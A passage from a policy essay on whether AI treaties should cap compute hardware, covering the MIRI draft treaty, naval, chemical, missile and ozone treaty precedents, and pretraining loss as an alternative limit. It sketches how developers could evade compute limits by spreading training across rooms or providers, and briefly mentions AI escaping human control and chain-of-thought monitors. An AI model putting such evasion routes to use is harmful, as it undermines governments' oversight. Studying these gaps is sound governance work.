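OpenAI's GPT-5 was an earlier sign that the largest training run need not produce the best model. It used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A cap on pretraining compute set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the better model. This was not evidence that compute had stopped mattering, because GPT-5's smaller run was partly due to a chip shortage and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs.

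A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that one group of researchers has proposed raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Anthropic wants California's lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Both proposals respond to an ageing threshold, which more models pass as compute budgets grow and more capable models stay below as methods improve.

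Whether it is worse for a threshold to catch too many models or to miss dangerous ones depends on what the threshold is for. If it decides who must file a report, catching too many models creates extra paperwork, some of which a regulator can tolerate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this modest role, in which regulators use compute to select models for further testing, update the threshold, and add other measures. If the threshold sets a ban, as in the MIRI draft, there should be no models above it, so missing a dangerous model below it is the much more serious error.

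### Work that the limit does not count

Training usually keeps thousands of chips synchronised. After each batch of text, the chips share how the weights should change. This requires very fast links and is the main reason frontier developers build such large data centres. Other methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites communicate much less, so they can be further apart and use slower connections.

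A cluster of sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Eight such clusters in separate rooms could do it in three months if splitting the work didn't slow them down. The MIRI draft covers this arrangement, because it treats chips that work together on a job as one cluster wherever they are. But each room would look like it held a permitted cluster, and inspectors would have to discover that the rooms were connected.

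Ansari describes a similar weakness in rules for companies that rent out computing power. A customer can divide a large job between several providers, none of which sees the total. Software that detects AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative conditions. It is less accurate when the training is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

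A training limit also leaves out the computation people use after training. The UK AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that giving AI agents a larger compute budget during a test, with the same weights, affects how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can solve. A model that was harmless when its makers tested it on a small budget could therefore become more dangerous, without further training, when someone with more money ran it for longer. The draft's cluster limit would restrict this somewhat, since running a model also needs chips, but a limit written only in training FLOP, like the one in clause 3 of the earlier list, would miss it entirely.

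Some of the computation that produces a model takes place outside its own training run. Developers can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the computation in the final run is a misleading measure of how much the capability required. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether the larger model's computation counts towards the smaller model's total, and what to do if somebody else owns the larger model.

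Research experiments are another gap. A laboratory may run thousands of small tests, each well below any limit, to find the method that makes its next large run more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If this is about right, cutting research compute to a tenth while labour stayed the same would slow progress to about 35 percent of its former pace. At the sixfold rate, a capability's cost would then take about three and a half years to fall tenfold, instead of 15 months. The effect could be larger, because the AI systems doing some of that labour also run on chips. The exponents are assumed, not measured, but they are a reason to limit a developer's total computing capacity rather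 than its biggest training run.

### Machines that the unit does not describe

Even ordinary digital chips are starting to have different TPPs at different bit lengths. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir_Nesov wrote that NVIDIA's Rubin generation is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, instead of the usual twice. If so, its TPP is 2.2 times as high at 8 bits, and under the MIRI draft a party could count ten of these chips as either ten units or twenty-two.

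TPP is harder to define for less conventional machines. An analogue chip, for example, represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage, so it has no bit length to enter in the TPP formula. Suppose a chip has a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, each of which multiplies an incoming voltage by a stored value, and wires that add up the results. One pass through the grid performs a million multiply-accumulates, so if a pass takes 100 nanoseconds, the chip performs 10 trillion a second. Inspectors could estimate how many digital bits would be equally precise, but the estimate would depend on electrical noise. At four bits the chip would have a TPP of 80, and at eight bits 160.

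Photonic chips, which calculate with light, present much the same difficulty. The MIRI draft also defines AI chips as a subset of chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, and manufacturers often make photonic circuits with much coarser processes because the wavelength of light is large by comparison. A powerful photonic processor could therefore fall outside the definition, whatever its TPP.

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of nerve cells. Their units send brief signals called spikes, and a unit may do nothing until a spike reaches it. An incoming spike often triggers an addition without a multiplication, so the factor of two in the TPP formula no longer fits. TPP also measures a chip's top speed, but neuromorphic designs are attractive because most of the chip is idle most of the time, so the rating might be far from the amount of useful work the chip does.

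None of these machines has displaced digital chips in frontier training, and they may never do so, so they are a weak reason to reject hardware limits today. A better use of the evidence is to let the treaty's technical body add a new unit, because the parties will find it harder to agree on how to count a machine once one of them owns many.

### Can the limit move with the technology?

Defenders of hardware rules can accept nearly all of this and reply that the limits should be updated. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie expect technical thresholds to be imperfect and want governments to monitor and renegotiate them. Malicious groups could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but this would not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models, which Aarne and Petrie consider the most significant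 source of international risk.

A better algorithm can help large developers as well as small ones. If a method lets a small group do six times as much with its chips, a company with a thousand times as many chips can use it too, so the frontier will have moved by the time the small group reaches last year's level. Davidson's point about scale strengthens this argument, because some methods help large developers more. A limit defined relative to the leader is also easier to administer. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing.

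One assumption behind a moving limit is that danger is relative, which is reasonable for some dangers. Who is ahead matters if the fear is that one country will gain a military advantage, or that attackers will have better tools than defenders. But a system that can escape human control, or help somebody make a biological weapon, does not become safe because a better system exists elsewhere. If systems become this dangerous at some absolute level of capability, algorithmic progress will eventually bring that level within reach of people the moving limit does not cover.

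The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from published research, American models' output and methods that others have already shown to work. Half a year is not much time to find out what a new model can do and prepare everybody else for it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a new competitor could assemble a cluster from the large remainder.

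The reply works worst for an agreement to pause, which is the kind of treaty that most needs hardware limits. Under a pause, the leaders stop, so they no longer stay ahead of anyone who cheats. The limit would have to move down as methods improved, and eventually it would reach ordinary computers. In the LessWrong discussion, the user 2001zhaozhao concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore can't last as long.

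### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to slow the progress that makes its limits obsolete. It would restrict research that makes frontier models more capable or AI development more efficient. It also covers training spread over many sites, training methods for consumer hardware, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. These restrictions address nearly all the ways described above that limits go out of date, although new ways to use more computation after training would be covered only if they fell under the general wording on capability or efficiency.

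The new agency would divide this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and banned work, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. It could change these categories as technology developed. A treaty with precise chip limits would therefore depend on some of the most general wording in its text. The phrase "more efficient" covers methods nobody has thought of yet, and it could also cover a student's change that makes a program use less electricity.

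The US government has restricted knowledge before, with mixed success. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about nuclear weapons, and the government has imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. In 1979 it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a restriction was constitutional.

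For AI, the approach assumes that governments can recognise the research and that most of it needs either large computers or a research community that publishes openly. Tadepalli's model lends some support to the second assumption, because a limit on chips would also limit experiments. Methods that work only at large scale would be especially hard to discover on sixteen H100s. But the restriction can't erase what people already know, including methods that companies have found but not published. An efficient algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a state that secretly discovered one could keep it hidden until it was ready to use it.

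The ban would also have to cover research done by AI systems. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. A government enforcing the ban would then need to know what its scientists were studying and what questions people were giving to the models the treaty still allowed.

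## Has general wording lasted longer than specific wording in earlier treaties and laws?

Governments have limited technologies by treaty for more than a century, sometimes with exact numbers and sometimes with broad descriptions, so there is some evidence on which lasts longer. A new technology can make a clause ineffective by falling outside it, or leave the parties unable to agree whether the clause covers it. But treaties often end for political reasons that better drafting would not have fixed, so those endings are poor evidence about wording.

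### Tons and inches

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. They limited these "capital ships" almost entirely by numbers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches or displace more than 35,000 tons, so 525,000 tons was enough for fifteen battleships of the largest size.

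The numerical limits worked for battleships. The navies scrapped old ships, cancelled unfinished ones and, with a few agreed exceptions, started no new ones for years. But a warship counted as a capital ship only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches, and the treaty set no total for smaller warships. The major navies therefore built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which historians call treaty cruisers.

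In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped their total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built each Mogami-class cruiser with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier left a similar gap because it covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty removed that minimum before the ship was finished.

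Designers also got more fighting power from each permitted ton. Britain put all nine heavy guns of HMS *Nelson* forward of the bridge, which shortened the part of the hull that needed thick armour. Other countries built ships heavier than the treaty allowed. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, officially 10,000 tons, went to Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff realised that it was well over the limit. Foreign navies could count ships but could not normally check their weight, because the treaty had no inspectors.

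A bigger change was the rise of aircraft. The treaty limited carriers, but it let navies convert into carriers some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped. The United States made the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan made the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Twenty years later, carriers decided the main battles in the Pacific. The meaning of the battleship limits had not changed since 1922, but battleships had become less important.

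The negotiators had expected technology to change, so Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The London treaty shows that revision could work while the governments wanted it. However, Japan also wanted equality with the American and British fleets, a demand that no definition of a cruiser could have settled. In December 1934 it gave notice to terminate the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns.

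For about fourteen years, the specific limits restrained the ships they named, while navies competed in everything else. Capital ships were also slow to build and hard to hide, so rivals had more warning of them than they would have of a new training method.

### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best case for general wording. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Such chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and amounts fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It lets a waterworks keep tanks of chlorine while banning an army from putting chlorine in a bomb.

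The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely monitor. The ban extends to chemicals that aren't on these lists, such as chlorine when it is used as a weapon.

The Novichok nerve agents were a harder test. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret, and the negotiators had left them off the schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied responsibility but did not argue that the attack was lawful because the agent was unlisted. The ban already covered the agent, so nobody had to amend the convention first.

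The omission still mattered for inspection because governments had no routine duty to declare production of an unlisted agent, so inspectors had much less chance of finding it. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the schedules, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019 the parties adopted versions of both, which were the first changes made to the schedules. The changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

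The convention has separate revision rules for its schedules and its main text. A change to a schedule can pass without a vote if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects. If a party objects, the full conference decides. An amendment to the main text fails if a single party votes against it at the amendment conference. Because the main text is so hard to amend, its general definition had to work without being updated.

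The Chemical Weapons Convention's general wording did not settle every case. The treaty's permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic-like drug into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The ban stayed in force while governments disagreed for nineteen years about whether the exception allowed this. In December 2021 the parties decided, against Russian opposition, that police may not use such drugs as aerosols.

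A test of purpose also suits nerve agents better than it would suit AI. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to make a large quantity of Novichok, so the quantity alone reveals the purpose. A frontier model may do legitimate work for millions of people and still be able to help an attacker, so its owner's purpose is much weaker evidence of whether it is dangerous.

### "Other physical principles"

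The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows that general wording can cover a new technology and still cause a serious dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles because each feared that the other would be more likely to strike first if it had a good defence. Article II defined such a defence by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and added that it was "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

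The negotiators knew that somebody might one day use lasers instead. Agreed Statement D, a supplementary text, covered future systems "based on other physical principles". If either country created one that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on it would be subject to discussion and agreement.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which studied lasers and other weapons, some of them for use in space. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in 1985 that the United States could test a laser in space. He read Article II of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as covering only the three components it listed, because otherwise the negotiators would not have needed Statement D to address new ones. On this reading, Article V didn't apply to lasers, and Statement D restricted only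 their deployment.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn and the Soviet government. They argued that "currently" made the three components examples of 1972 technology, and that the treaty defined the systems by their function. Statement D still had a purpose under their reading, because Article III allowed each side a small number of fixed, land-based defences and the statement prevented either side from installing lasers there without the other's consent.

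The second, narrow reading seems to fit the text better, because the first, broad one makes the word "currently" almost redundant. But no court could impose the narrow reading, and the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments held talks, could decide nothing unless both agreed. The Reagan administration insisted that the broad reading was correct but promised to follow the narrow one in practice, and Congress refused to fund tests that the narrow reading would have prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. American domestic politics had restrained the programme at least as much as the treaty's wording had.

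The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice. The Bush administration withdrew so that it could defend the country against missiles from states such as North Korea. Its first system used ground-based interceptors and radars, the kind of technology that the treaty had named most clearly.

A treaty can also allow for changes in technology through the notice period it sets for withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that limits training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that saw an outsider catching up could then leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

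A government might also claim that new technology had released it from a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in the passage Finke quotes, allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining duties. A clause like Statement D would make the claim harder to defend because it would show that the parties had foreseen new technology.

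### Lists that governments can change quickly

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by restricting chemicals that it lists by name. Its first list had eight: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons. The parties agreed to halve their consumption of the CFCs by the late 1990s, but within a few years scientists had shown that these controls were too weak. The protocol survived because it included two procedures for revising it.

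An adjustment changes the amount or timetable for chemicals already on the list. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. It binds all parties, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

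The parties have often used both procedures at the same meeting, which makes it easy to compare their speed.

| Meeting | Change | Procedure | Months until in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 | Adjustment | 8 |
| London, 1990 | Add more CFCs and two solvents | Amendment | 25 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the end of CFC use forward to 1996 | Adjustment | 10 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Add HCFCs and methyl bromide | Amendment | 19 |
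| Kigali, 2016 | Add HFCs | Amendment | 26 |

The deadlines in the table are for developed countries, which had to act first. For amendments, even the last column understates the delay, because a country that ratifies late is bound late. The United States did not ratify the Kigali Amendment until 2022. (Its negotiators had also agreed that it would not take effect before 2019.)

The fast procedure did not cover substitutes. As manufacturers phased out CFCs, they turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Each group needed its own amendment. A general ban on "substances that deplete the ozone layer" would have covered HCFCs from the start, but not HFCs.

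The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for specific rules, but it worked partly because manufacturers could replace CFCs with harmless substitutes. Under a hardware treaty, substitution can defeat the purpose, because a developer that replaces restricted chips with unrestricted ones may be able to build the same dangerous system. Few companies made CFCs, and governments gave up little by phasing them out compared with what they might think they would lose by limiting AI.

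### The critics of neutral drafting

Greenberg studied the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Congress hoped this wording would spare it frequent revisions, but copyright law has needed many since, and courts have treated equivalent technologies differently. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, describes the four problems that Greenberg blames.

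One problem is that legislators who write a general rule commit themselves to applying it to inventions whose harms and benefits they can't foresee. Greenberg compares Congress to a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not the combustion engine. The internet was a change of the second kind, and nobody in 1976 could know whether old copyright rules would serve their purpose there.

Greenberg calls another problem the penumbra, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies. In Hart's example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may not cover an ambulance or a pram. General laws can have especially wide areas of doubt, and legislators may leave these laws unchanged for too long because they believe a neutral law needs no updating.

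Judges may also reach different results depending on whether they look at what a system does or how it works. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying its owners, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs. Greenberg's last problem, pretense, is that "neutral" rules may favour established businesses by holding newcomers to a law written for older technology.

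Greenberg proposes specific categories of technology, with an agency to decide whether a new invention is equivalent to something in one of them. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts the remedy, because several narrow categories would create several uncertain boundaries in place of one, and copyright owners might have to wait for the agency's decision before they knew their rights. Anyone drafting a chip list would face the same difficulty whenever a new processor resembled two of its entries.

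Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), as Ojanen summarises it, gives a different reason for specific wording: laws that name technologies can be better because parliaments have to reconsider them more often. American law on pen registers, which record the numbers that a telephone dials, shows why this might matter. In 2001 Congress extended the law to "routing" and "addressing" information, which let investigators collect data about internet communications under rules devised for telephones. As people moved more of their lives online, investigators could learn more about them under the same wording, without a new vote.

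Ohm's argument is strong for surveillance but weaker for arms control. When a law that authorises wiretaps goes out of date, the police may lose a power until legislators act, which protects the public. An outdated treaty list of dangerous hardware puts the public at risk, because it lets developers build what the list was meant to stop. Reopening a treaty also gives a reluctant government a convenient moment to leave.

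Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, thinks both sides expect too much of drafting. Technological change can make an old rule uncertain, too broad, too narrow or pointless, and no wording prevents all of these. Bennett Moses would rather ask whether the whole legal system, including courts, agencies and law reform bodies, keeps treating technologies fairly as they change. The missile treaty illustrates the point, because no institution could settle disputes about its general wording.

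In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson gives the fullest defence of general law, contrasting old principles such as liability for harm with "bespoke but brittle rules" for particular inventions. Fraud law, for example, applies whether the culprit uses a letter or a chatbot. Agencies can also become so burdened by procedure that they stop updating their specific rules. But Dickinson is defending the common law, which judges refine case by case and which usually provides a remedy after somebody has suffered harm. A treaty against uncontrollable AI would not have a steady stream of cases to refine it, and its parties would want to act before any harm occurred.

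### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains both general and specific wording, so the two can be compared within one law. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act, so the original scheme of sorting AI by use was out of date before the Act passed.

The Act's definition of AI has aged better. According to Ojanen, industry and EU member governments pressed for a narrow definition centred on machine learning, which would have given companies more certainty. The final definition also covers systems based on logic and encoded knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that neutrality required a narrower focus on machine learning that people can't interpret. Ojanen answers that singling out one AI technique would have been less neutral.

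The rules that legislators added for general-purpose models have two tiers. All providers must publish a summary of their training data and follow EU copyright law, and most must also supply technical documentation and instructions. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

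Like France, Germany and Italy, DOT Europe and other industry groups objected that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not types of technology. But the original design would have left the most capable models largely outside the Act until someone used them for a listed purpose.

Ojanen thinks the added rules made the AI Act more durable because they widened what it covered. That also helps explain why the Washington treaty's numbers aged worse. A ship just below the treaty's threshold escaped the battleship limits altogether, whereas a model below the AI Act's added threshold still has to comply with the rest of the law.

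The 10²⁵ figure is also easier to correct than a fixed limit. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and exceeding the FLOP count only creates a presumption that they do. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the number, as DeepSeek-R1 does. The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, though Parliament and the member governments can object.

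Changing rules quickly can make them less democratic, a concern Ojanen takes seriously. Delegated acts avoid a full parliamentary debate, and much of what the Act's general requirements mean is worked out by private standards bodies in which industry is influential. In a treaty between governments that don't trust each other, the equivalent question would be who controls the body that changes the numbers.

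The Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it is too early to say that it has lasted. Ojanen calls its resilience "merely potential". Legislators were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating, because they could add the new rules fairly easily. If it had appeared after the Act passed, they would have had to amend the Act.

### A neutral treaty waiting to start

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these treaties that is about AI, and governments wrote it in general terms so that it would last. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, compares it with the Council's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which has stayed relevant for decades. The cybercrime convention defines a computer system as a device that processes data automatically under a program. In 2012 its parties confirmed that this definition included smartphones,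 without changing the text. They eventually needed a new protocol on obtaining electronic evidence across borders, which opened for signature in 2022.

It is too early to tell whether the AI convention will be as durable, because it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Only the EU has ratified it so far, and its ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council.

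General wording made the convention easier to sign. Hoxtell reports that during the negotiations, the European Commission and many EU governments preferred wide participation to a more demanding text. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, resisted binding duties for private companies. Parties can now choose how to address the risks from private companies. Hoxtell expects this compromise and the national security exemption to help the convention survive but weaken its effect. China took no part, and Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the convention under President Trump.

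Ratification has been harder. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, mentions ordinary delays in parliaments and ministries, but also a more political reason. Once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties will start to interpret it. Governments may worry that those interpretations will narrow their choices at home, since ratifying a general text partly means accepting how it is later interpreted.

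The EU has already dealt with this by declaring, when it ratified the convention, that it would apply the principles to private companies through the AI Act, as the Dutch government's treaty database records. The AI Act contains a FLOP threshold, so companies in the only place where anyone has ratified this technology-neutral treaty will be subject to its principles through a law that is partly technology-specific.

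### How much weight the cases can bear

These are a few well-known cases, not a random sample. Political disputes ended the naval and missile treaties, so how long they lasted doesn't show how good their wording was. The two treaties that have lasted longest with wide membership, on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, use opposite kinds of definition. In both, the parties could revise the lists without reopening the whole treaty, and most governments had little use for what they were giving up. An AI treaty would allow such revisions only if negotiators provided for them, and it would probably restrict something many governments want to use.

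General definitions covered things that their drafters had not listed, notably Novichok agents and smartphones, whereas specific limits repeatedly led to designs that fell just outside them. But the general definitions also left room for disputes, which lasted eight years over space lasers and nineteen over incapacitating drugs. Specific limits made the parties' obligations clearer, and the parties to the ozone treaty kept its limits useful by revising them repeatedly.

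Even the ozone treaty's adjustments might be too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it would drop to less than a third of its starting level in the eight months that the fastest ozone adjustment took, and to about a twentieth in the twenty months between the first proposal to list the Novichok agents and the change taking effect.

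## What could a treaty limit instead of hardware?

Negotiators who did not want to keep revising chip limits could instead limit how well a model predicts text, how well the finished model scores on tests, what its developer does, or what the system causes in the world. For any of these limits to work, governments have to be able to define what they are limiting, measure it before harm occurs, and compare it across developers, who should find it hard to manipulate. A technology-neutral rule should also apply whatever the system runs on, including machines that nobody has built yet.

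| Limit on | Can governments define it? | Can they measure it before harm? | Can they compare developers? | Is it hard to game? | Does it fit any substrate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Yes, for a fixed text and encoding | Yes, early in training | Only on shared text | No | Any chip, but not any type of model |
| Capability scores | Yes, as a list of tests | Usually, but only once a model exists | Fairly well | Harder for companies than for states | Yes |
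| Developer conduct | Partly | Yes | Yes, if they agree on terms | No, because of exemptions | Yes |
| Effects or uses | Only loosely | Rarely | Rarely | No, because parties can dispute the words | Yes |

### Predicting text

To calculate pretraining loss, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

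L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave token i. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, their losses would be 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the average loss, L, would be 1.03. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e to the power of L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for L.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. In the post that proposed a shared measure, Pachocki matched several loss values to what the models could do. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

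| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

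Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. That milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Developers would then agree on another limit and milestone. This would be an industry standard, but governments could put the same limit in a treaty.

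Developers have used loss for years, whereas tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them. A limit based on loss also doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Du (2024) provides some experimental support for using loss. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, they did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

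Du held the training text, tokens and model architecture fixed, but these differ between rival developers. Pachocki concedes this weakness of loss as a measure and three others: loss does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reduce its prediction error to zero, and the lowest achievable error is unknown. That would make it hard to space successive limits sensibly. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. Equal steps in a treaty could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

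### Neutral about chips, but not about text

A loss limit would apply to a model whether it ran on an NVIDIA chip, a Huawei chip or a photonic processor, as long as it assigned probabilities to tokens. But whether a model broke the limit would depend heavily on how its developer divided text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The first splits the file into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.8, while the second uses 200 longer tokens and averages 1.0. A rule that prohibited an average loss below 0.9 would ban only the first model.

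Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would fix this. Both models need about 0.29 bits per byte, which is 200 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2). According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested this unit when Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could compare that figure directly with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Rival governments would find it much harder to arrange shared tokens and test text.

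A treaty that limits a model's loss would also have to specify the text and units used to measure it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the losses that Kaplan published for Anthropic's models. Among the released models, they run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. If a treaty banned models with a reported loss below 0.7, it would ban Claude 1 and allow GPT-6.2 Astra.

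A shared test text would solve part of this problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a competent third party could assemble one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Making it fair would be harder. Pachocki notes that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their performance on OpenAI's code is a poor guide to their general abilities. For the same reason, a test text made mostly of English and computer code could understate the abilities of a model trained mostly on Chinese.

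Text-diffusion models start from noise or blanks and refine many words together instead of predicting the next token, so their developers train them against a different measure. Inspectors might be able to estimate a comparable loss for these models, but they would have to agree on the method. A treaty that relied on loss alone would also need a rule for systems that do not produce text.

### Kaplan's reply

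Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks it tracks capability much better than total training compute does. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

OpenAI's older models provide the clearest evidence. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are general chat models, while OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

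| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

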